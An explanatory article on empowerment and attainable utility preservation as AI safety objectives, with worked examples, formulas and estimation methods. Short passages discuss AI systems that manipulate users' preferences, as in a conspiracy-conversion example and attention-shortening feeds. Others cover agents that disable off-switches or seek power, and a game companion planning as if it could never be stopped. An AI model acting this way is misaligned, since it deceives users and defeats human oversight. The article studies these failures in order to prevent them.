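# Empowerment and Agency Measures as Safety Objectives for AI

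## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Empowerment, in artificial intelligence research, is a measure of how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. It is measured in bits, a unit from information theory, and grows with the range of outcomes the agent could bring about at will. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a possible drive for organisms and robots that have no particular task. A smaller body of work uses empowerment and related measures as safety objectives. Some researchers propose that an AI system should raise or protect the empowerment of the people it serves, instead of guessing what they want. Others propose limiting the AI system's own power.

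Both proposals address the problem of how an assistant can act well for a person whose goals it does not know. ("Assistant" here means any AI system whose objective is under discussion, whether chatbot or household machine. Many papers say "robot".) For example, suppose a person is in a hall with doors to a kitchen, a study, a workshop and a cellar. The kitchen and study are open, but the workshop and cellar are locked, and the assistant holds the keys. At the next step the person will walk through an unlocked door, so the assistant must decide before then what to do with the keys.

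### Learning what the person wants

The usual answer is to find out which room the person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, from the person's behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recasts the task as a two-player game, now called an assistance game. Only the person knows the reward function, and the assistant starts with a probability for each candidate. Each player sees what the other does, and both receive the person's actual reward. A machine that copied a coffee drinker's reward function would seek coffee for itself, whereas the assistant in this game is rewarded only when the drinker is better off. The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as an expert would alone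 is in general not the person's best policy, because a less efficient action can convey more about the goal. For example, someone in the hall who wants the workshop might stop to point at its door.

For years researchers could solve such games only in simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applied them to a building task in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. Its assistant plans ahead using a neural network that predicts the person's actions and rewards, and in a human study it significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to complete their buildings. Goal inference can therefore work at scale, at least when the person has a specific structure in mind and doesn't change it.

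One objection from critics is that the same behaviour can fit different goals. Suppose the assistant has watched the person choose the kitchen over the study every morning, but the workshop was never an option. The record fits both someone who longs for the workshop and someone who dreads it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that under the standard models of human choice this ambiguity is harmless as long as the learned reward is used only in the environment where the system learned it. They found no such guarantee for a new environment, such as the one created by unlocking a door. They also found that a mild error about how people weigh the future, or about what their actions lead to, can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Assistance games reduce the problem, because the person can point and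 the assistant can ask, but they do not remove it. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes, what the assistant should conclude from a single action depends on the person's entire policy, so a wrong belief about how someone tends to act makes a clear signal misleading.

Changing goals are harder to accommodate, since the 2016 definition treats the reward parameters as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob initially rates the first exposure at −100, but once converted he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at the time he gives them, converting him is the optimal policy over any horizon longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues compared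 eight ways of deciding whether to count the earlier Bob's preferences, the later Bob's or some mixture. They found that each either rewards influence people would reject or is so cautious that the system does nothing in many settings. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a milder version in recommender systems, where a feed that optimises for immediate enjoyment may shorten its users' attention spans and so change what they are inclined to want.

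### Acting without knowing

An assistant that cannot tell which room a person wants to enter could unlock both doors, so that the person can enter either one, even if they change their mind. An objective of this type is goal-agnostic, meaning that the assistant can pursue it without knowing or inferring what the person wants. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017) proposed such an objective as a way to achieve some of the aims of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, such as protecting and obeying people, without first teaching a machine what "harm" means. The paper explicitly presented it as a heuristic, not a complete account of ethical behaviour. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trained assistants on a version of the objective in small games, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to language models that complete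 a programmer's code.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) take the idea furthest. Their working hypothesis is that a completely goal-agnostic approach is enough to make AI systems both useful and safe. The system could maximise human power, or it could pursue some other aim under a constraint, for instance that total human power must not fall below its starting level. They warn that there may be no policy that satisfies such a constraint. They also describe a middle ground between this approach and assistance games, in which the system starts by treating all goals alike and gives some of them more weight as evidence comes in.

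Heitzig and Potham's goal-agnostic system does not try to decide which goal a person has, but it still needs a model of how the person would act given each possible goal, so a mistaken model of behaviour can still mislead it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes less, since its method requires only that the environment contain identifiable human actions.

Part of the motivation is practical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports the first large-scale evidence, drawn from real conversations with AI assistants, of a meaningful potential for disempowerment, and warns that optimising for short-term user satisfaction may make systems more disempowering. Evidence of this potential is weaker than evidence that people lost control of anything, but it shows why user satisfaction is a doubtful substitute for either kind of objective.

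The rival proposal turns to the AI's own power. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) floated the idea of penalising a system's own empowerment, so that it stays out of positions from which it could easily do damage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, objected that empowerment is too sensitive to the way a designer happens to encode the actions, and put forward attainable utility preservation instead. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Write $Q_i(s,a)$ for the best total score the agent could still expect on auxiliary function $i$ after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\varnothing$ for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

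$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the reward for its task and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The absolute value means that gains in ability cost as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that dodges its off-switch ends up better able to score than one that accepts shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would let the dodge through. In small grid-shaped test worlds, five random auxiliary functions were enough to steer agents away from side effects that nobody had listed for them. The variant that learned without a model of its world nevertheless failed the off-switch test, because the benefit of disabling the switch arrives some steps after the act.

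Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), aims for smart agents that have limited impact and do not seek power on their own initiative, for use while the full alignment problem remains unsolved. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes a form of attainable utility preservation one of five separate terms in an agent's objective and ranks the safety terms above the task.

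In the hall, these proposals lead to different actions. An assistant that raises the person's empowerment unlocks the doors. Under attainable utility preservation, the assistant incurs no penalty for keeping the keys. Handing them over lowers its own ability to get into the workshop, which is penalized if any auxiliary function concerns the workshop. The formula contains no term for the person, so an AI that gains no power may still leave people with very little power.

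### States, policies and bits

Nearly all the work on these measures uses the same mathematical framework, the Markov decision process. A *state* is a complete description of the situation, which here means where the person stands and which doors are locked. An *action* is a move available in that state. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of reaching each possible next state after taking a given action in the current state, and a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

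Outcomes further off usually count for less. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^t$, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead outcomes count. Some measures ignore everything after $n$ steps. Others have no cutoff and rely on the discount, which gives a typical look-ahead of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or ten steps for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. The horizon can change how a measure rates a state. For example, if the cellar has a back door to the street, a measure with a one-step horizon will rate the cellar as just another room, while one with a longer horizon will rate it as the way out of the house.

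*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable $X$ that takes value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Four equally likely rooms give 2 bits, and two equally likely rooms give 1. *Conditional entropy*, $H(X|Y)$, is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains on average once $Y$ is known. *Mutual information* is the difference between them, or how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. For a person's action $A$ and the state $S'$ that follows, it is

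$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'|A).$$

Take the hall with all four doors unlocked and a person who picks among them at random. Before the choice, an observer faces 2 bits of uncertainty about where the person will end up. Once the observer knows which door the person took, none remains. The mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. Other arrangements give other values:

| Situation in the hall | $H(S')$ | $H(S'\|A)$ | $I(A;S')$ |
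|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors unlocked, each equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four unlocked, each equally likely | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Four unlocked, chosen with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Four unlocked, person always takes the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four unlocked, but each door leads to a random room | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, the person may still end up anywhere, but the choice of door has no effect on where, so there is variety without control. The row above also gives zero, but there the doors work and the person has a fixed habit. Strictly defined, empowerment is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing could produce, so it is still 2 bits for this person. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour, which is 0 here.

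These figures assume that the person leaves the hall. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that, in any deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. If the person could also stay put, the hall would offer $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits with two doors unlocked and $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits with four.

One more idea recurs throughout: a model of people who mostly, but not always, do what serves their goals. A *Boltzmann-rational* person takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

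$$P(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the person can expect from that action followed by the best possible play, and β sets how reliably the person picks well. Let the workshop be worth 1 to the person and every other room 0, with all four doors unlocked. At β = 0 the choice is random and the person reaches the workshop a quarter of the time. At β = 1 the figure is 48%, and at β = 3 it is 87%. With only one alternative to the workshop, the person at β = 3 would get there 95% of the time. In this model extra options carry a price in mistakes, which strict empowerment does not register.

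### Proved, measured and assumed

If the assistant unlocks both doors, the person's empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2. This calculation doesn't show whether the person is better off, since the cellar stairs may be rotten, or whether they have more control over the assistant than before. The case for this kind of safety objective depends on links such as the one from bits to the ability to reach goals, or the one from that ability to wellbeing. Each link has one of three statuses.

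A link is *proved* if a theorem establishes it under stated conditions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a lower bound on the reward a Boltzmann-rational person obtains, in terms of effective empowerment. The conditions include a long horizon and goals spread evenly over all possible states, and human goals are not spread this way. A link is *measured* if experimental results support it. In the gridworld tests, for example, preserving the ability to pursue random goals also avoided unlisted side effects. A link is *assumed* if it is a premise with neither kind of support. In their survey, Salge and colleagues set out three hypotheses behind the research programme, including that empowerment yields behaviour useful for a range of later goals, and wrote that the work so far was not conclusive for any of them. A single paper can contain more than one kind of link.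 Heitzig and Potham prove that certain axioms force certain formulas for human power, but their claim that maximising the resulting measure is safe and useful remains a working hypothesis.

The distinction matters more when empowerment is an objective than when it is only a descriptive statistic. A rough indicator can be adequate when nobody is optimising it, but a capable system that searches hard for ways to raise it will find states where the indicator is high and the thing it stood for is missing. This is Goodhart's law, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which the indicator fails. A link measured in a gridworld may therefore fail under stronger optimisation even if earlier tests showed no sign of a problem. A theorem does not weaken under optimisation, but it applies only while its conditions hold, and a powerful assistant may change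 those conditions, for instance by changing how the person behaves.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise this worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective defined over outcomes brings about catastrophe unless its designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people value. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount yields good outcomes. A weak system's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a more capable one will behave well. The theorem supports limiting what AI systems can do, but it is also a reason for caution about giving a highly capable system a fixed formula for human power as its objective.

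Any proof that optimising an objective is beneficial applies only to an assistant that actually optimises it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls the belief that training produces such an assistant the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and points out that approximation, estimation and optimisation errors can all prevent this.

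## Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv took their measure from the theory of communication. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005) they treat the agent as a sender, its actions as the signal, and its own later sensor reading as the message that arrives. Imagine that the agent could do anything at all for the next $n$ steps. How much information could it push through the world and back to its own sensors? Engineers call the most that a channel can carry its capacity, and $n$-step empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

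$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S_{t+n}$ is the state that follows the last of them, and $p(a^n)$ is a way of choosing among the sequences at random. The maximum runs over every such way of choosing. (In the 2005 definition $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent senses. Many later papers put the full state of the world in its place.)

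For the hall, the formula gives 1 bit when two doors are open and 2 bits when four are open. The person reaches these values by choosing each open door equally often.

Noise lowers the figure faster than one might expect. Suppose a switch sends the person to the kitchen or the study, but 10% of the time it misfires and does the opposite. The best the person can do is to choose each setting half the time, which makes $H(S')$ equal to 1. Once an observer knows the setting, the remaining uncertainty is

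$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47,$$

so the empowerment is about 0.53 bits. One misfire in ten costs nearly half the control, because nobody can tell in advance which presses will go wrong. At a misfire rate of 50% the empowerment is zero. At 100% it is back to 1 bit, since a switch that always does the opposite of its label carries as much information as one that always does what the label promises. That is the right verdict for someone who has learned about the reversal, and the wrong one for someone who hasn't.

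An agent that seeks empowerment uses the maximising distribution only to score states, and then heads for states with high scores. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* gives the example of an agent at the top of a cliff. The agent values the option of jumping but will not jump, because it would have few options left at the bottom. If its footing is unreliable, it will also stay back from the edge.

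### Finding the maximum

The best way of choosing is easy to guess for a symmetrical switch, but most channels are lopsided. For example, a person in the hall can either wait or push a door to the study that jams half the time. Waiting always leaves them in the hall, while pushing leaves them in the hall or the study with equal probability. How often should they push for the outcome to carry as much information as possible about the choice?

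The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which both Salge and colleagues and *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) set out for empowerment. In bits, it runs as follows:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Compute how likely each outcome is overall, $p(s') = \sum_a p(a)\,p(s'|a)$.
3. Score each action by how far its own outcomes depart from that overall pattern: $d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|a)\log_2 \frac{p(s'|a)}{p(s')}$. The average score, weighted by $p(a)$, is the current estimate of empowerment.
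4. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and go back to step 2. Stop when the estimate barely moves.

For the jamming door the rounds look like this:

| Round | Probability of pushing | Score for waiting | Score for pushing | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
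| 3 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Each round shifts some probability to waiting because its outcome is more distinctive. As waiting becomes more common, its outcome becomes less distinctive, and the two scores converge to 0.322 bits.

Why is this the true maximum and not merely a place where the procedure gets stuck? For a fixed channel, mutual information is a concave function of the action probabilities, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes. Its graph is a single hill without lesser peaks. The algorithm also never steps downhill. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) shows the reason by writing mutual information as itself the result of a maximisation, over ways of guessing the action from the outcome. Each round finds the best guesser for the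 current action probabilities, and then the best action probabilities for that guesser, and neither move can lower the value. Finally, the scores show how far there is still to go, because in every round

$$\sum_a p(a)\,d(a) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E} \;\le\; \max_a d(a).$$

After round 1 the answer must lie between 0.311 and 0.415, and after round 3 between 0.320 and 0.359. The bounds meet when the scores are equal. Every action needs to start with a probability above zero, because the update only multiplies probabilities and so cannot raise one from zero.

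The guarantee holds for a finite channel with known, fixed probabilities. An assistant meant to raise someone's empowerment has a harder problem, because its own behaviour is part of the channel. Capacity is a convex function of the channel, so a search over the assistant's policies can stop at a local maximum below the global one. The exact calculation also requires much more computation as the number of steps grows. An agent with five moves has 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and nearly 10 million over ten. Larger environments therefore need learned estimators, which introduce their own errors.

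### What a person could do and what they do

A person in a hall with four open doors who always goes to the kitchen has 2 bits of empowerment but no effective empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues intended the 2-bit result because they wanted to measure what an agent could do. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) credit the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy and explain it with a hiker. A hiker on a summit has high empowerment because many trails lead down, while effective empowerment comes from actually taking different trails. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes empowerment as a rating of a state and effective empowerment as a rating of a set of policies from that state.

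The main argument for the effective version is that an assistant can only observe how people actually behave. To estimate the maximum, it would need to know what would happen under behaviour it has never observed. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adopts the effective version for this practical reason.

However, an assistant may act differently depending on which version it maximises. Suppose two of the four doors are locked and the person always takes the kitchen door, which is unlocked. Unlocking the two locked doors would raise empowerment from 1 bit to 2 but leave effective empowerment at 0, so an assistant that maximises effective empowerment has no incentive to unlock them. If it can influence the person's habits, it has an incentive to persuade the person to pick at random between the two doors that are already unlocked, because this would raise effective empowerment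 from 0 to 1 bit. Strict empowerment gives no such incentive because it doesn't depend on the person's habits.

Strict empowerment also ignores whether the person knows that a door is open. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. A person with four open doors who wrongly believes that one is locked has 2 bits of objective empowerment and about 1.58 bits of subjective empowerment. Ideally, we would measure what the person can actually do, given both the world and their understanding of it. The paper calls this true empowerment but has no workable definition of it.

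### How far ahead to look

The horizon $n$ is the only number that the definition leaves entirely to the designer. Salge and colleagues illustrate its effect with a 10-by-10 maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. With a horizon of five steps, the empowerment of a cell ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, corresponding to 11 to 46 reachable cells, and well-connected cells score highest. With a horizon of one step, a prisoner who has room for one step in every direction scores as high as someone in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, and the measure can no longer be used to tell good positions from bad ones. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that no situation is better for them than any other.

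An assistant that is scored on a person's empowerment is indifferent between actions that leave the score the same. Suppose the horizon is an hour and the assistant locks someone in the cellar for ten minutes. The person can still reach every room before the hour is up, so their empowerment has not fallen. At long horizons, only losses that the person cannot undo in time lower the score. Short horizons leave out losses that come later. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* points to environmental law, which restricts what people may do now in order to prevent damage later. An assistant with a short horizon would count the restriction as a loss but would not count the damage that the law prevents.

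Ji and colleagues consider the state at a random stopping time instead of after exactly $n$ steps, using a discount factor that makes nearer outcomes count for more. This makes the choice of horizon less rigid, but the designer still has to pick the discount factor.

In the maze, empowerment over a short horizon is a rough substitute for empowerment over a long one, since cells with high five-step empowerment also tend to be close, on average, to all the others. Salge and colleagues warn that this depends on the world being much the same throughout. In a related grid with a box that the agent can push, the relationship no longer holds wherever the box is beyond the horizon.

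### Plans that react

The 2005 definition considers sequences of actions that the agent chooses in advance and carries out without observing anything along the way, which is not how people live. Suppose a lever moves someone from the hall to the kitchen or the study. The direction that leads to each room changes at random from day to day, and a sign beside the lever shows today's arrangement. Someone who chooses a direction before reading the sign is equally likely to end up in either room, whichever direction they choose, so the lever gives them 0 bits of empowerment under the original definition. If they read the sign first, they can reach whichever room they like and have 1 bit of empowerment.

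Capdepuy's version of empowerment allows for reactions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, set it beside the original. It takes the maximum over policies that can respond to each observation, and replaces mutual information with *directed information*:

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}; O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

Each term measures how much information the actions so far provide about observation $O_i$, beyond what the earlier observations provide. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) notes that this "closed-loop" value is never lower than the "open-loop" one.

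In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected the difference between open-loop and closed-loop empowerment to be small in most scenarios, and not worth the extra computation. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) then described a grid world where the two measures rank places in opposite orders. An agent in the open centre that follows a fixed sequence of actions, without observing where it is, becomes more likely to be thrown back to the start as the sequence gets longer. Open-loop empowerment is therefore lower in the centre than in a cramped corridor in the corner. For agents that observe their position and adjust their actions as they go, empowerment at the centre grows with the square of the plan's length.

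This matters for assistance because much of what helps people is information. In the lever example, an assistant that put up the sign would add one bit of closed-loop empowerment but no open-loop empowerment. An assistant trained on the open-loop measure would have no reason to warn or inform anyone during the period it is planning for.

### Which differences count

Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if only the page showing counts, but if the feeling in each hand counts too, the results differ and the reader has more empowerment. The mathematics doesn't determine which description of the result to use, so Klyubin and colleagues use whatever the agent itself perceives.

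An agent's empowerment depends heavily on what it can perceive. Salge and colleagues compare versions of a grid world with a box in the middle. When the agent can push the box but cannot perceive it, every position has the same empowerment. When the agent can perceive the box, positions near the box have higher empowerment, although the agent can bring about the same physical arrangements as before. If an agent remembered every action it had taken, each sequence of actions would lead to a different state, whatever happened outside the agent, and empowerment would be at its maximum everywhere.

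Finer measurement has a similar effect. *C-STEP* (2026) points out that in a world with continuous positions and no noise, empowerment is infinite in every state, because an agent could encode unlimited information in the decimal places of its final position. Whoever computes empowerment therefore has to choose how small a difference still counts, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists a "resolution convention" among the things the value depends on.

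Even with a sensible description of the state, the measure counts distinctions regardless of how much they matter. Suppose a patient can set a panel of 20 lamps to any pattern in a single action. There are $2^{20}$ patterns, so the panel contributes 20 bits, one per lamp. A switch that decides whether the patient receives a medical treatment adds only 1 bit. An assistant that maximises the total would give up the treatment switch to save two lamps. If the switch began to misfire 10% of the time, the total would fall by less than half a bit.

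Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer an interface with vast influence over things irrelevant to any goal the person might have, and reject one that would let the person reach every goal. The gap between the two interfaces' scores can be arbitrarily large.

The obvious fix is to leave the lamps out of the state description. This works only because the designer has decided that patients care about treatment and not about lamps, and a goal-agnostic objective was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary. A less drastic fix is to measure power by the goals a person could reach. The designer still has to list the goals, but doesn't have to guess which of them the person holds.

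### Three kinds of empowerment for Asimov's three laws

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, by Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani, was the first detailed attempt to use empowerment to guide robots that live among people. It proposes the measure as a replacement for Asimov's laws, which require a robot to keep humans from harm, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani were partly motivated by dissatisfaction with the off-switch as a safety device, because a robot that stops in the middle of a vital job can do harm.

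Salge and Polani replace each of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics with a channel capacity. *Human empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the human's later perceptions. A robot that maximises it should protect people and avoid obstructing them. *Human-to-robot transfer empowerment*, which replaces obedience, is the capacity from the human's actions to the robot's perceptions, and it is high when the human can reliably affect the robot. *Robot empowerment* is the capacity from the robot's actions to its own perceptions. It replaces self-preservation, because a broken robot has no empowerment.

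They tested the idea mostly in small two-dimensional simulations, by mapping how each quantity varied with the robot's position. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks the human's path but does not hurt the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets the human pass. This holds only when the human is near enough to use the opening. Human empowerment is low when the robot is right beside the human, because the robot is then in the way. Both blocking the laser and standing aside follow from human empowerment, without a programmed rule for either.

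Another simulation gives the robot a safety mechanism that shuts it down whenever it comes within a set distance of the human. The robot's empowerment is zero inside that circle and lower near its edge, because the human might step forward. A robot that maximizes only its own empowerment will keep away from people, and will stay farther away when they are less predictable. Transfer empowerment is instead higher in a ring at the edge of the circle, where the human can stop the robot by moving. Salge and Polani conclude that control over a shared part of the world is a limited resource, which the human gains here at the robot's expense.

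In a third simulation, the robot copies the human's movements whenever it can see them, and transfer empowerment is high all along the human's line of sight. Because the copying was part of the set-up, the simulation shows only that a responsive robot scores highly on the measure. It does not show that a robot would learn to be responsive. The robot also does not have to do what the human wants to score highly. Any consistent response counts, so a robot that always moved in the opposite direction would score just as well. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn such a robot's responses and use them as a simple language of command.

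The most elaborate behaviour comes from a dungeon game that Guckelsberger and colleagues built in 2016, with a computer-controlled companion that maximises a weighted sum of several kinds of empowerment. Threatened by two enemies, the companion first saves itself, then rescues the player, and then deals with its own remaining attacker. Asimov's ranking would have forbidden that order, though it may suit the player, who had health to spare and keeps an ally. In another version, the player could kill the companion with an arrow, so the companion never stood in the line of fire. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by having it assume that the player would never take such a shot. The fix leaves the objective unchanged and gives the companion a false belief about what the player can do. This is harmless in a game, but a robot with an off-switch that made the same assumption would plan as if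 nobody would ever use the switch.

These scenarios are measured results, but on a very small scale, and Salge and Polani are open about how much they assume. The robot needs an accurate model of what actions lead to, and it must be able to recognise the human and know what the human can do and perceive. In the simulations, the human and the robot each sense only their own position. If both could perceive everything, human empowerment and transfer empowerment would be the same quantity, and the replacements for the first two laws would be identical. The calculations look only a few steps ahead and use action sequences fixed in advance, so neither the human nor the robot can respond to the other within that horizon, which is a weakness in a theory of interaction.

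They also leave open how to weigh the three quantities. A strict ranking like Asimov's would not work, because some tiny gain in human empowerment is nearly always available, and the robot would never act on the other two. A weighted sum would need weights that the theory does not supply. Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot maximising human empowerment over a long enough horizon would keep itself in working order and stay responsive without separate instructions, because people build robots to extend their own options. This link is so far only assumed. As the maze shows, empowerment values also flatten out over long horizons, so at the horizon the conjecture needs, most of the robot's choices may score about the same.

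## Estimating empowerment in large environments

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm computes empowerment exactly, but it has to go through every sequence of actions and every state that could follow. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) puts the amount of computation at around $N^K S^2$ for $N$ actions, $K$ steps and $S$ states. Each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences, and each extra object multiplies the number of states. A 5-by-5 grid with one person and two identical blocks has 6,900 possible arrangements, and with ten blocks it has 49 million. If the states are camera images, even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possibilities. The algorithm also needs the probability of every outcome, which nobody can write down for a kitchen or a website.

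In large environments, researchers estimate empowerment from samples of behaviour. If an assistant's objective is to raise the estimate, it matters whether the estimate can be too high, too low or both.

### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende's method works like a guessing game. Someone in state $s$ picks a sequence of actions at random. A neural network sees where they started and where they ended up, and guesses what they did. Good guesses are possible only if the actions made a difference to the outcome. Write $q(a|s',s)$ for the probability that the network gives to sequence $a$. Then

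$$I(A;S'|s) \;\ge\; H(A|s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A|S',s)\right].$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the actions before anyone sees the outcome. The second is zero if the network always assigns probability 1 to the actions taken, and negative otherwise. The two sides are equal when the network's probabilities match the true ones.

In the hall with four open doors, $H(A|s)$ is 2 bits if the person picks each door equally often. A network that recognises every room gives the correct estimate of 2 bits. If it can't tell the study from the workshop, the estimate is 1.5 bits. If it has learned nothing and gives each door a probability of 1/4 whatever it sees, the estimate is 0. A bad network can therefore make a powerful person look powerless, but no network can raise the right-hand side above 2 bits.

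The method needs only records of starting states, actions and end states, and the states can be raw images. It produces a value for each starting state. Training alternates between the same two steps as Blahut-Arimoto, with neural networks in place of tables. However, the final estimate has a weaker guarantee than the formula. Mohamed and Rezende constrain the entropy of the actions, because in some continuous models the maximum would otherwise be infinite. They then train another network to predict the resulting value directly, and its prediction can be too high or too low.

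Mohamed and Rezende checked the method against exact values in rooms with at most 400 states and a horizon of five steps. In a two-room environment, the correlation was 1.00 and $R^2$ was 0.90, which suggests that the estimates ranked the positions correctly but were somewhat off in scale or level. An agent deciding where to go needs only the ranking. They also tried worlds too large for exact calculation, including a maze where the agent walls itself off from flowing lava. The agent's behaviour in these worlds looks sensible, but they could not check how accurate the estimates were.

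### Measuring the spread of outcomes

An assistant that learns alongside a person needs estimates much faster than this. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulate several random sequences of actions from the current state and use the variance of the end states as a simpler substitute for mutual information. In their experiments with a spacecraft-landing game, ten simulated sequences per state were enough.

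The method requires a simulator and returns a measure of spread, in units of squared distance instead of bits. This measure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on empowerment, and it can rank situations in the wrong order. For example, if a person can reach only two points, ten metres to the left and ten metres to the right, the variance is 100 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If another person can reach any of 21 points spaced one metre apart over the same range, their empowerment is 4.4 bits, but the variance is only about 37.

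Noise is a bigger problem, because the variance is just as high when each door in the hall leads to a random room. Du and colleagues say their measure assumes that noise is similar in every state and small compared with the effects of actions. They compared the measure with known empowerment values for a pendulum, and both were highest when the pendulum was upright. They left a rigorous study of the measure's properties to future work.

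They also measured how a rough estimate affects the assistant's performance. In a small gridworld, they trained one assistant on a count of distinct end states and another on a rougher estimate, the variance of the end states. When the person started trapped in a corner, reaching the goal took an average of 5.2 steps with the first assistant and 8.8 with the second, which occasionally blocked the goal.

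### Subtracting two scores

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* estimates empowerment from records of what the person did and what happened later, without needing a simulator or a model of the world. It uses a contrastive method, in which a network receives a situation and several candidate later states, one that actually followed and others drawn from elsewhere in the records. The network scores each candidate, and training raises the score of the correct one relative to the rest.

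The method trains two such scores. The first, $f_1$, depends on the situation $s$, the person's action $a$ and the later state $s^+$. The second, $f_2$, leaves out the person's action. After ideal training,

$$f_1(s,a,s^+) = \log \frac{p(s^+|s,a)}{p(s^+)} + c_1, \qquad f_2(s,s^+) = \log \frac{p(s^+|s)}{p(s^+)} + c_2.$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $p(s^+)$, the overall frequency of the later state, which would be hard to estimate:

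$$f_1 - f_2 = \log \frac{p(s^+|s,a)}{p(s^+|s)} + (c_1 - c_2).$$

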